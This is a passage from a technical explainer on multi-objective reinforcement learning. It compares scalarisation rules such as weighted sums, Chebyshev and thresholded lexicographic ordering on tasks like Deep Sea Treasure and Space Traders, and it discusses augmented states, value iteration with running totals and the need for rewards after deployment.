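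The ideal point here is (128, 3), which is 4 better than the best value of each objective. The treasure worth 50 falls short of this point by 78 in value and 17 in time. Weights of 17/95 on treasure and 78/95 on time make both weighted shortfalls about 14.0. The table also includes TLO, which puts treasure first, with a threshold of 37, and time second.

| Return (treasure, time) | Weighted sum: highest wins | Chebyshev: lowest wins | TLO: clipped treasure, then time |
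|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −0.6 | 22.7 | 1, then −1 |
| (24, −13) | −6.4 | 18.6 | 24, then −13 |
| (50, −14) | −2.5 | 14.0 (1st) | 37, then −14 (1st) |
| (74, −17) | −0.7 | 16.4 | 37, then −17 |
| (124, −19) | 6.6 (1st) | 18.1 | 37, then −19 |

Under TLO, three treasures reach the threshold and the quickest of them wins. Moving the threshold selects each of the ten treasures in turn.

TLO is the older rule in reinforcement learning. Gabor and colleagues tested it in 1998 on tic-tac-toe, not on a problem with a concave front. The agent's first priority was to avoid losing, and its second was to finish quickly. They compared it with an agent that learned only from the result of the game, and checked both by searching all the positions that could arise. The agent with two criteria avoided losing in 85 to 100% of the possible endings, depending on the opponent it had trained against, compared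 with 73 to 76% for the other agent. Exploration explained most of the difference. The second criterion started at zero for moves the agent hadn't tried, which made them look attractive. When the researchers gave the single-criterion agent a standard exploration rule, it did about as well.

Their version also clipped values at the threshold during learning, which they warned could lose optimal solutions. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food on average, and an action leads to 20 units or none with equal probability. The action averages 10 units, which is enough, but an agent that clips each future value at 10 before averaging gets 5 and rejects it. Later versions store the full values and clip them only when the agent chooses an action.

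### The 2013 experiments

Chebyshev scalarisation was already common in evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by mutation and selection, when Van Moffaert and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning. They ran the same Q-learning algorithm on the original Deep Sea Treasure, once with a weighted sum and once with the Chebyshev rule. They used 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over 50 trials of 500 iterations each. The learning rate and exploration rate were both 0.1, and the discount factor was 0.9.

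The weighted sum found two of the ten Pareto-optimal policies, the ones that collect the nearest treasure and the largest. Discounting makes distant treasures less attractive, and by the formula the switch between the two policies comes at a treasure weight of about 0.30 with discounting, compared with 0.128 without it. The results fit this, with seven of the weight settings always leading to one policy and the remaining four to the other.

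The Chebyshev rule found eight policies. It almost never found the treasure worth 24, which is only one step closer than the treasure worth 50. With an ideal point of (128, 3) and no discounting, the rule selects the treasure worth 24 only if the weight on treasure is between 0.125 and about 0.14, and varying the weight in steps of 0.1 misses that range.

The researchers compared sets of policies by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the policies found and a poor reference point, here no treasure after 25 steps. The weighted sum scored 762, of which the largest treasure contributes 124 × 6 = 744 and the nearest adds 18. The Chebyshev rule averaged 938.29, and the complete front scores 1,155. Any eight policies that include the largest treasure would score at least 977, so the average trial must have found fewer than eight or missed that treasure.

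The second task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent tries to minimise the time, the number of accelerations and the number of reversals. With 64 weight settings, the Chebyshev rule found 38 non-dominated policies and the weighted sum found 25. For most settings, the weighted-sum agent didn't get out within the 500-step limit. This failure suggests that the Chebyshev rule also helped the agent to explore. The shape of the front can't explain it, since every weighting has a best policy whatever that shape is.

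With fixed weights of 0.6 on treasure and 0.4 on time, the Chebyshev agent found six different policies. Van Moffaert and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a robot could learn several options without new settings. It is less useful to a user who chose the weights to express a preference. With the ideal point above, the largest treasure scores 8.8 at these weights and the next best scores 32.4, so that user would want the largest treasure every time.

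The paper concludes that the method does not depend much on the weights. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé are more critical in their slides for another project, *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They list three problems with scalarisation, including the Chebyshev kind: the user must set weights in advance, performance depends heavily on them, and some of the front remains undiscovered. Their alternative uses no weights, and the agent instead chooses the action whose vector adds the most hypervolume to the vectors it has already visited. This method concentrated on only five treasures, but *gTLO* gives its hypervolume as 1,040.24, well above the Chebyshev result.

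### Choosing again at every state

The returns in the table cover whole trips from the starting point. During a trip, the agent chooses again at every cell, using Q-values that cover only the rest of the trip. If it doesn't keep track of the time it has already used, a non-linear rule can make it switch to a different treasure partway through.

Suppose TLO puts time first, with a threshold of −14, and treasure second. At the start, the treasure worth 50 is the best one within the limit, and the submarine sets out along the surface. After three steps, the treasure worth 74 is 14 steps away, so it now appears to be within the limit and the submarine heads for it. Two steps later, the largest treasure is 14 steps away, and the submarine changes course again. It arrives after 19 steps, five over the limit, although every choice obeyed the rule.

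The Chebyshev rule has the same problem. With the weights from the table, the treasure worth 50 has the best score at the start, 14.0. Its shortfall in value stays the same during the trip, while the time left to every treasure shrinks. After four steps along the surface, the treasure worth 74 has a better score, 13.1.

A weighted sum avoids this because the steps already taken lower every option's score by the same amount. Van Moffaert and colleagues wrote that their algorithm, like ordinary Q-learning, is sure to converge with enough sampling. But *gTLO* points out that the Q-learning update assumes that rewards add up, which they no longer do after passing through a non-linear function.

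TLO does work state by state if the threshold applies to treasure, because the whole treasure reward comes at the end, so the amount still to come equals the trip's total. In general, the agent needs the augmented state, and even then average values can mislead it if chance affects the outcome.

### When the estimates are too high

So far the rules have used correct values. But Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it updates towards the highest estimate for the next state, which is often too high by chance. This problem is well known in agents that use neural networks or other approximations instead of a table.

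Vamplew and colleagues tested how much such errors matter for three rules. They reduced DST-Mixed to a single choice among its ten Pareto-optimal policies and used the policies' true values instead of learning them. Before each choice, they drew new random weights for the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule, or a new random time threshold between −20 and 0 for TLO. Then they added an error to the true values and applied the rule. They repeated this 1,000 times per rule for each size of error, from 0 to 5.

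In the first version, every value of every policy was too high by the same amount $\delta$. This makes no difference to a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1:

$$\sum_i w_i (v_i + \delta) = \sum_i w_i v_i + \delta$$

All the scores rise by $\delta$, so their order stays the same. In the experiment, the weighted sum made no mistakes at any error size.

Errors sometimes changed which policy the Chebyshev rule chose, because the same error can affect policies differently. An error of $\delta$ reduces a policy's weighted shortfall by $w_i\delta$, where $i$ is the objective with the largest weighted shortfall for that policy. With weights of 0.65 on treasure and 0.35 on time, an error of 2.5 reduces the weighted shortfall by about 1.6 if that objective is treasure, but by only 0.9 if it is time. In one of the paper's examples, this difference moved the choice from the seventh policy to the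 sixth, in order of increasing treasure.

TLO made the most mistakes. Under a time threshold of −13, for example, the policy with a true return of (18.5, −14) is one step too slow. In this experiment, the utility of a policy that misses the threshold is its time, so this policy gets −14 and ranks eighth out of ten. Adding 2.5 to every value makes its return appear to be (21, −11.5), which meets the threshold, so its utility becomes its treasure, 21, and it ranks first. Policies that already met the threshold gain only 2.5. The agent therefore picks a policy that breaks the time limit. Adding 1 or more would have been enough to make this policy appear to meet the threshold.

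Even tiny errors caused TLO to make many wrong choices, and with large errors almost all its choices were wrong. Its mistakes also lost much more utility than the Chebyshev rule's, measured as a share of the loss from the worst possible choice.

In the second version, each value had its own random error between 0 and $\delta$. These errors also affected the weighted sum, because they raised the values of some policies more than others, but it remained much more reliable than TLO. The Chebyshev rule chose wrongly more often than the weighted sum, but for larger errors its relative loss of utility was slightly smaller.

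Vamplew and colleagues suggest that composite rewards based on changes in utility, as in the method by Cai and colleagues, may reduce this sensitivity, because the agent learns a single number. However, people can then no longer inspect the agent's estimates for each objective.

### Non-linear selection with neural networks

Vamplew and colleagues added errors by hand, so their experiment doesn't show how large a trained network's errors would be. *gTLO* provides some evidence from networks, on a version of Deep Sea Treasure where the agent sees only an 84 × 84 greyscale image of the screen.

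The network has shared layers that process the image and a separate output section for each objective. The section for time also receives the treasure threshold as input. Each training episode uses a threshold drawn at random from 100 values between 0.5 and 100, so a single network learns to act under all of them. When the agent updates its time estimate, it considers only next actions that satisfy the treasure threshold. An earlier tabular method updated each objective's estimate using the next action that was best for that objective alone. That method still learned the task, but in this network the resulting bias badly damaged learning.

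The comparison used ten runs of 250,000 steps for each method. One baseline was dTLQ, an earlier deep-learning version of TLO that trains separately for each threshold.

| Method | Average hypervolume (maximum 1,155) | Share of the ten policies found |
|---|---|---|
| gTLO | 1,154.6 | 98% |
| gTLO, one network per threshold | 1,150 | 98% |
| dTLQ | 907.7 | 66% |
| Weighted sum | 762.0 | 20% |

The two methods with separate training had an advantage, since their thresholds came from prior knowledge of the front. Even so, gTLO, which shares one network, first found the complete front after about 61,000 steps on average, compared with about 142,000 for separate networks.

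These results are consistent with the warning about overestimation. The thresholds here apply to treasure, and most treasures differ enough in value that a small error can't make one appear to meet a threshold it doesn't. For example, the network would have to overestimate the treasure worth 24 by 13 for it to appear to meet a threshold of 37. gTLO missed only the policies that reach the treasures worth 2 and 3, in one run out of ten. Each of these policies is correct for just one of the 100 training thresholds, so there is little room for error.

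The second test came from manufacturing. In deep drawing, a press pushes a sheet of steel into a die to form a cup, and the agent sets the force on the sheet's holder five times during the process. It has to keep the cup's walls even and use little material, while friction varies randomly from cup to cup. The weighted sum found solutions only near the two ends of the front, even in a run with four times as many episodes, while gTLO also covered the middle.

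Both tests have only two objectives, and in both the reward with the threshold comes at the end of the episode. gTLO requires this timing, so it could not enforce a limit on something the agent uses up along the way, such as the submarine's air.

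## A fairness task: why the agent must keep track of its rewards

The submarine in Deep Sea Treasure changed course partway because it ignored the steps it had already taken. The problem is harder when an agent's rewards depend on chance, because the agent then can't work out its past rewards from where it is. Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale give a two-step example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*.

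The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses one of the same two rewards. The utility is the smaller of the two totals and is calculated separately for each episode, so the criterion is ESR. An agent that remembers the first reward picks the other one, so it finishes every episode with (4, 4) and a utility of 4.

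An agent that sees only the state can't tell the two cases apart. Suppose it picks (4, 0) with probability $p$. Half the time the first payment was also (4, 0), and it scores only if it picks (0, 4). The other half is the reverse:

$$\text{ESR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4p = 2$$

The probability $p$ cancels, so every policy of this kind averages 2, whether or not it randomises.

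The gap can be much larger than a factor of two. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each objective is the benefit to one of $n$ users. The utility is the geometric mean of their totals, which is zero if anyone gets nothing. One user, picked at random, receives 1. The agent then gives 1 to everyone except a user of its choice. If it remembers who received the first reward, it leaves that user out and the utility is 1. Otherwise it has to guess, and its average utility is $1/n$.

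Under SER, the agent could simply toss a coin to choose its action at the second step of Vamplew and Foale's task. The average total would be (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, although half the episodes would end with (8, 0) or (0, 8). An agent that can't randomise still needs memory, because always choosing (4, 0) gives an average total of (6, 2). Mertens, Alegre and colleagues write in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) that non-linear utility calls for a record of past rewards under both criteria, but in this task randomness can replace that record under SER.

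### The augmented state and the selection rule

The remedy is the augmented state. In the algorithm by Vamplew and colleagues, it has three parts:

$$s^A_t = (s_t,\ \mathbf{P}_t,\ \gamma^t)$$

Here $\mathbf{P}_t$ is again the discounted total of the rewards so far, and $\gamma^t$ records the time step. The agent chooses the action with the best estimated total for the whole episode:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ u\big(\mathbf{P}_t + \gamma^t\, \mathbf{Q}(s^A_t, a)\big)$$

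The vector Q-values still cover only future rewards. Multiplying them by $\gamma^t$ discounts them back to the start of the episode, so the agent can add them to $\mathbf{P}_t$.

In the two-step task, suppose the first payment was (4, 0). The Q-values of the two actions are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and maximin gives both a utility of 0. Adding the past payment changes them to (8, 0) and (4, 4), with utilities of 0 and 4, so the agent correctly chooses the second action. Adding past rewards also stops the submarine from switching to the treasure worth 74 partway through its trip. After three steps, its total is (0, −3) and that treasure is 14 steps away, so the whole trip counts as 17 steps and exceeds the limit of 14.

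Learning works as before, except that the table has a separate entry for each combination of state, total and time, and each update uses the next action that the new selection rule ranks highest.

Fan and colleagues use the same rule for choosing actions but keep a smaller table, with one entry per action in each environment state. When updating an entry, their algorithm picks the next action by the utility of future rewards alone. They prove that the entries converge, but each entry then describes what the agent would receive if it ignored its past from that point on. In their simulation of a taxi that serves several routes, the agent still achieved a higher geometric mean and a higher plain average when it added past rewards to its Q-values than when it used the same table without them.

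### Why the time step matters

With discounting, the same future rewards are worth less to an agent that reaches a state later. Under a linear utility function, this reduces the future value of every option by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The order may change under a non-linear function, because the rewards the agent has already collected do not shrink along with the future ones.

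Suppose the delivery robot uses maximin on parcels and letters, with $\gamma = 0.5$. It delivers four parcels on its first step, then reaches a depot either directly or after one more step with no reward. Its total is (4, 0) in both cases. At the depot it can choose a route with a Q-value of (0, 16) or one with (8, 12).

| Arrival at the depot | Total with (0, 16) | Total with (8, 12) | Better route |
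|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step, $\gamma^t = 0.5$ | (4, 8), utility 4 | (8, 6), utility 6 | (8, 12) |
| After 2 steps, $\gamma^t = 0.25$ | (4, 4), utility 4 | (6, 3), utility 3 | (0, 16) |

The two arrivals have the same location and accumulated rewards, but the best route from there differs. If the augmented state left out the time, both arrivals would share one table entry, and Vamplew and colleagues warn that the agent might never settle on a stable policy. As far as they knew, nobody had identified this need to include the time in multi-objective Q-learning. They store $\gamma^t$ instead of $t$ because the step count can grow without limit, while $\gamma^t$ stays between 0 and 1.

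### When no memory is needed

Memory is unnecessary when $u$ is linear, and also when the agent has the same total every time it reaches a given state. The second condition holds when all rewards come at the end of the episode, and in the tree-shaped environments mentioned earlier.

Vamplew and Foale add fully deterministic environments to the list, but this exception fails when the best policy visits a state more than once with different reward totals. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a robot taxi with three time steps left before it must recharge. It starts in neighbourhood A and can serve a ride where it is or drive to neighbourhood B. Serving only A yields (3, 0), and driving to B straight away yields (0, 2). The balanced result, (1, 1), requires one ride in A, a drive to B and a ride there. Nothing is random,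 but a fixed choice for each neighbourhood can't achieve this result, because the taxi must first serve in A and then leave. A taxi that chooses at random in A gets the balanced result at most a quarter of the time.

An agent that uses the selection rule may need $\mathbf{P}$ to find the best policy even when that policy depends only on the state, as it does for the submarine.

### Computing the best policy with a running total

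Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the highest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Rewards the agent has already received don't affect its choice. Peng and colleagues show that this can lead to the wrong choice when the utility is the product of two objectives. Suppose the agent can choose between future rewards of (1, 1) and (10, 0). Judged on future rewards alone, the first is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent already has (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second is far better, with a product of 100 against 11.

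Their extended Bellman equation includes the running total and the number of steps left, $k$, out of $T$:

$$V(s,\mathbf{P},0) = u(\mathbf{P})$$

$$V(s,\mathbf{P},k) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\ \mathbf{P}+\gamma^{T-k}\mathbf{R}(s,a),\ k-1\big)$$

With no steps left, the value is the utility of the total. With one step left, the agent considers each action, adds its reward to the total and averages the resulting values over the possible next states. The calculation continues backwards to the start. In the two-step task, the value after a first payment of (4, 0) is the larger of $u(8,0)=0$ and $u(4,4)=4$. It is also 4 after (0, 4), so the value at the start is 4.

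$V$ is a single number, the expected utility of a whole episode. The method therefore optimizes ESR directly, as does the composite reward based on changes in utility. The method assumes that each action in each state has a fixed reward. To fit the two-step task, a designer would replace the random payment with a random move to one of two states, each with its own fixed payment.

The algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), carries out this backward calculation for every state and every possible total. Discounting can produce a vast number of different totals, so RAVI rounds each component down to a multiple of a step size $\alpha$. For $d$ objectives, its running time grows in proportion to

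$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^d$$

Peng and colleagues prove that for any margin $\varepsilon$, a small enough $\alpha$ produces a policy whose expected utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The proof requires a smooth utility function, meaning that a tiny change in the total causes only a small change in utility, so it doesn't cover functions that drop suddenly at a threshold.

Because $d$ is an exponent, the number of rounded totals grows quickly with each added objective. With 100 steps and $\alpha = 1$, there are about $100^2$, or 10,000, totals for two objectives and $100^5$, or ten billion, for five. The guarantee requires a much finer grid. For maximin with two objectives and a margin of 0.1, the paper's formula gives $\alpha = 0.0005$, which means about 40 billion totals.

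Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Fan and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for maximising the expected geometric mean could also divide indivisible goods fairly. In their reduction, each state represents an item, and each action gives it to one user. Even approximating the best division to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every number of users. The corresponding SER problem, by contrast, can be solved efficiently.

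Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a taxi in a 15 × 15 grid, with two to five queues of passengers and 100 steps per episode. The taxi carries one passenger at a time, and each queue is a separate objective. The table gives averages over ten runs. Welfare Q-learning is the method by Fan and colleagues. Rotation learns a separate policy for each queue and follows each for an equal share of the time. Its figures come from the better of two versions.

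| Queues | Geometric mean: RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Rotation | Minimum: RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A weighted sum with equal weights scored zero on both measures in every setting. RAVI always had the best geometric mean. On the minimum, rotation beat RAVI with two queues and matched it with three, even though rotation uses only a clock and keeps no record of rewards. An exact solution could not lose to another policy in the same environment. RAVI probably lost because of rounding, since the experiments used $\alpha = 1$, far coarser than the guarantee requires.

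In a second task, an agent collects resources among enemies, and its utility falls steeply once its damage exceeds 2. RAVI scored 3.40, and the next best method scored 1.44. Both tasks are deterministic, so the experiments don't show how well RAVI works when outcomes are random. RAVI also requires the transition probabilities and rewards as input. Peng and colleagues describe a version that learns them by exploration, with a similar guarantee, but they did not test it.

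In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) avoid a table of totals by learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their agent also receives the state, the running total and the time step. They consider an exact calculation impractical even for small environments because the totals can take a continuous range of values.

### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent uses its rewards only to learn, so its engineers can remove whatever measures the rewards once training is over and the policy is fixed. An agent with an augmented state uses its rewards in every decision, so it must keep receiving them after deployment even if it never learns again. Vamplew and Foale write that earlier researchers overlooked this because they mostly studied agents during training.

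The agent must keep track of its rewards because the utility function is non-linear. The paper presents this requirement as a difference between multi-objective and conventional reinforcement learning, but a conventional agent trained on a composite reward for changes in utility also needs the running total of its rewards.

Tracking rewards in a video game or simulator requires no extra equipment, because the program that computes them is still available after training. It is harder with physical robots. To train robots that fold clothes, open doors or handle liquids, researchers have installed thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to work out the rewards, although the robots act on camera images. A robot with an augmented state still needs this equipment after training, unlike one trained on a single ordinary reward. If a reward sensor fails, the robot can no longer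 follow its policy properly, even if its cameras work. Rewards computed from a simulator's internal variables may be impossible to measure on a real robot.

Mertens and colleagues describe a case in which the running total matters for people's health. A company assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances for 30 days. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives an average dose of 17.5 units a day. This is below 25, the daily level around which the paper's utility function for short-term harm drops. But 30 such days add up to 525 units, well above the corresponding monthly level of 400. Doses also vary randomly, so a good schedule depends on what each worker has actually received. A scheduling agent would therefore need dose readings for as long as the company used it.

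### Replacing the rewards with a model

If measuring rewards after deployment is too expensive, the agent can use a reward model, a learned function that predicts the vector reward from the state, the action and the next state. Reward models are common in training language models from human feedback, where they must infer rewards from people's preferences. Learning a reward model is easier here because the true rewards are available during training, so the model can learn from recorded examples.

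A reward model suits SER well. In earlier work with Richard Dazeley, Vamplew and Foale argued that when rewards are random, an agent pursuing SER should track the expected reward of each transition instead of the actual one. Such an agent already needs the model during training and can keep it afterwards.

ESR depends on what happened in each episode, which an average can hide. Vamplew and Foale show this by adding a choice at the start of their two-step task. The agent can either take the random payment as before and then choose (4, 0) or (0, 4), or take another route that always gives a total of (3, 3). If the agent can see its rewards, the random payment is better because it always leads to a utility of 4.

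Suppose engineers deploy this policy with a reward model that has learned the average of the first reward, so it outputs (2, 2) in every episode. The agent never encountered that total during training and may behave unpredictably. Whatever it does, it cannot tell which reward came first, so it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. A policy trained for hidden rewards would take the other route and receive 3 every time. Vamplew and Foale conclude that if rewards will be unavailable after deployment, engineers should train the agent on the model's rewards from the start.

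This advice works in their example but can fail in a slight variation. If the second step also offered a payment of (2, 2), the modelled total for the random payment followed by this option would be (4, 4), a utility of 4. An agent trained entirely on modelled rewards would therefore prefer it to the guaranteed utility of 3. But the true total would be (6, 2) or (2, 6), so the agent would score 2 every time. It would do better if its engineers showed it only the model's reports but judged each training episode by the true rewards. Vamplew and Foale suggest adapting methods of this kind from research on partially observable environments, where training can use privileged information that the agent won't have once it is in use.

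## Space Traders and a three-state task: when average values mislead

An agent that tracks its rewards knows what has happened so far in the current episode. Under SER this may not be enough, because utility depends on the average over all episodes, including those that turned out differently. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows the problem in Space Traders, a task with only two decisions.

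A ship delivers a shipment from its home planet, A, to planet B and returns with the payment. The agent chooses a route for each leg. The direct route is fairly short, but pirates may stop the ship. The indirect route avoids the pirates but takes longer. Teleportation takes no time but fails more often. If a leg fails, the episode ends. The first component of the vector reward is 1 for a successful return to A and 0 otherwise. The second is minus the time taken.

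| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1.0 | (0, −12) | – | (0, −12) |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B to A | Indirect | 1.0 | (1, −10) | – | (1, −10) |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
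| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

The user wants the lowest average time that still gives at least an 88% chance of completing the round trip. This is an SER goal, since a single trip either succeeds or fails, and only an average over many trips can be 88%.

With three routes for each leg, there are nine deterministic policies. The second leg happens only if the first succeeds, so flying direct to B and indirect back takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 units of time on average.

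| Route to B | Route back | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.0 | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.9 | 19.9 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 0.85 | 12 |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.61 |
| Direct | Teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Teleport | Direct | 0.765 | 6.715 |
| Teleport | Teleport | 0.7225 | 0 |

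Three policies reach 88%, and the fastest takes the direct route out and the indirect route back. No weighted sum selects it, because a mixture of two other policies beats it on both objectives. No weighted sum selects the treasure worth 50 for the same reason.

### Why the agent takes its risk on the wrong leg

Suppose the agent uses TLO with a threshold of 0.88 on success and then minimises time. The values at A depend on what the agent will do at B, so we start with the choice at B.

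At B, the agent has received 0 for success so far, whichever route it took. Its Q-values are (1, −10) for the indirect route, (0.9, −7.9) for the direct route and (0.85, 0) for teleportation. Only the indirect and direct routes meet the threshold, and the direct one is faster, so the agent always takes it from B.

At A, the Q-values, which are based on a direct return, are (0.9, −19.9) for the indirect route, (0.81, −12.61) for the direct route and (0.765, −6.715) for teleportation. Only the indirect route meets the threshold, so the agent learns to take the indirect route out and the direct route back. The best policy Pareto-dominates this one because it succeeds equally often but takes 14.5 units of time instead of 19.9.

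The user's target allows a 12% risk of failure. One direct leg carries a risk of 10%, but two together carry 19%, so the agent can fly only one leg direct. It should choose the outward leg, where flying direct saves 6.5 units of average time, compared with 2.1 on the return. But a ship that has reached B has lost nothing in this episode, so the agent judges the return leg as if the outward leg had carried no risk. It therefore always flies direct on the return leg and can't also do so on the outward leg without exceeding the 12% limit.

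The augmented state doesn't correct this. It distinguishes the three ways of reaching B by the time used so far, but TLO compares success first, and the running total for success is 0 in all three cases. The augmented state still lacks information about the ships that never reached B.

The same flaw can make an agent too cautious. Vamplew and colleagues reproduce a planning example from Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati (2007), who analysed the problem before MORL researchers noticed it. An action that costs 1 leads to branch 1 with probability 0.2 and to branch 2 with probability 0.8. At branch 1, one plan costs 50 and always succeeds, and another costs 10 and succeeds half the time. At branch 2, one plan costs 30 and succeeds 75% of the time, and another costs nothing and always fails. The aim is to find the lowest cost that gives at least a 60% chance of success.

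The cheap plan at branch 1 misses the target on its own, so a local rule selects the safe plan, which gives an overall chance of success of 80% at an average cost of 35. The cheap plan would give an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70%, still above the target, at an average cost of 27. If the probabilities of reaching the two branches were swapped, the cheap plan would lower the overall chance to 55%, and the safe plan would be right. Branch 1 itself is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only information from branch 1 can be correct in both.

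This failure requires SER, a non-linear utility function and random transitions. With a weighted sum, the best choice at B doesn't depend on what happens to the ships that don't reach it.

### Three attempted repairs

In experiments published in 2025, Ding and colleagues tested the basic algorithm and three ways to repair it. They ran each method 20 times, for 20,000 episodes per run, and counted a run as a success if the agent's final policy was the best deterministic one. They used a constant learning rate of 0.01 and one that fell steadily from 0.01 to zero, so that random results affected the estimates less over time.

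The task also has two variants. The first swaps the times for the two legs, so the best policy is to go out indirectly and return directly, with an average time of 15.5 against 18.7 for the reverse. In the second, an extra state delays the failure of a direct flight from A by one step.

| Method | Task | Correct runs of 20, falling rate | Correct runs of 20, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | Original | 0 | 1 |
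| Changed rewards | Original | 20 | 10 |
| Changed rewards | Extra state | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-task statistics | Original | 20 | 15 |
| Whole-task statistics | Swapped times | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of whole policies | Original | 20 | 14 |
| Choice of whole policies | Swapped times | 19 | 13 |
| Choice of whole policies | Extra state | 20 | 10 |

With a falling learning rate, the basic algorithm settled on the indirect route out and the direct route back in all 20 runs, as the calculation predicts. With a constant rate, it did so in 13 runs. In four others it chose the indirect route both ways, and in two it chose a policy that misses the target.

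The first repair changes the success reward for a failed leg from 0 to −1 and moves the threshold from 0.88 to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 to match. The algorithm adds up the expected reward of each step, not the actual one, so an agent that has flown direct arrives at B with −0.1. Another direct leg would add 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold. The indirect leg adds 1, for a total of 0.9, so the agent now takes it. These totals aren't exact, since direct flights both ways average 0.62, but they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

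This fix depends on the penalty coming at the same step as the risky choice. In the variant with the extra state, the penalty comes one step later. A ship that reaches B after a direct flight therefore has a total of 0 again, and the agent makes the same mistake as before. Ding and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on finding a suitable reward for every task.

The second repair, Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS), tries to supply the missing information. For every state $s$, the agent estimates the probability $p(s)$ of visiting it in an episode, the average total reward on arrival $\mathbf{P}(s)$, and the average return $\mathbf{E}_{\text{not } s}$ of the episodes that miss it. It then ranks actions by an estimate that covers all episodes:

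$$\mathbf{U}(a) = p(s)\,\big[\mathbf{P}(s) + \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\big] + \big(1-p(s)\big)\,\mathbf{E}_{\text{not } s}$$

Suppose the agent always flies direct from A. It reaches B in 90% of episodes with a total of (0, −6), and the other 10% end with (0, −1). The formula gives 0.9 × (1, −16) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (0.9, −14.5) for the indirect route back and (0.81, −12.61) for the direct route back. Both match the true averages for the whole trip, and the agent correctly chooses the indirect route.

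With a falling learning rate, MOSS found the best policy in all 20 runs of the original task and in none with swapped times. Its statistics come from all training episodes, including those in which the agent explores, so even if the agent prefers the indirect route to B, it sometimes tries the others and fails to arrive. For the direct route back to meet the threshold, $p(s)$ must be at least 0.88/0.9, or about 97.8%, and exploration kept it below that. MOSS chose the direct route out and the indirect route back in both tasks, and the breakdown of its final policies was the same in both at either learning rate. Its perfect score on the original task is therefore weak evidence that it takes account of other branches correctly.

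In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, the honours thesis that preceded the paper, Ding (2022) also tried a version with separate phases for learning and for gathering statistics. The agent followed only its current policy while gathering statistics. This version didn't solve the problem either.

The third repair removes the choice at B. The agent picks one of the nine policies at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. It learns only nine vectors, one per policy, which approach the averages in the table of policies. With a falling learning rate, it found the best policy in 59 of 60 runs across the three tasks. This supports the diagnosis that choosing separately at each state causes the failure. The method is impractical because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With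 three actions and 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion policies.

Ding and colleagues also describe K-learning, a method Vincent published in 2024 that finds the best policy in most runs. It stores values for whole histories instead of single states, so a table of these values grows exponentially with the number of states.

### The part played by noise

Choosing among whole policies also isolates the effect of noisy estimates. With a constant learning rate, the same method found the best policy in only 37 of 60 runs, although it made no choices along the way.

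If an entry moves 1% of the way towards each new result, its estimate of a 90% chance of success never settles. It keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is as large as the gap between 0.90 and the threshold of 0.88. Two policies with an 85% chance of success are only 0.03 below the threshold, so an ordinary run of luck can lift either one's estimate over it. In one run, direct flights both ways, which succeed 81% of the time, twice had enough successes in a row to appear to meet the threshold.

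As in the overestimation experiments on DST-Mixed, the threshold turns small errors into large losses. Ding and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning has some protection against this. An error in one action's value can only reverse the order of actions that are nearly equally good, so the agent loses no more than the size of the error.

The falling learning rate dealt with the noise in these experiments, but it can't correct the choice at B, so the basic algorithm only reached the wrong policy more reliably. The agents also used small tables, so all their noise came from randomness in the environment. Ding and colleagues expect more trouble with neural networks, which add their own errors. They think the problem may have gone unreported partly because early benchmarks had so little randomness. Three of the first four widely used tasks, including Deep Sea Treasure, were fully deterministic.

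### Two good outcomes with a bad average

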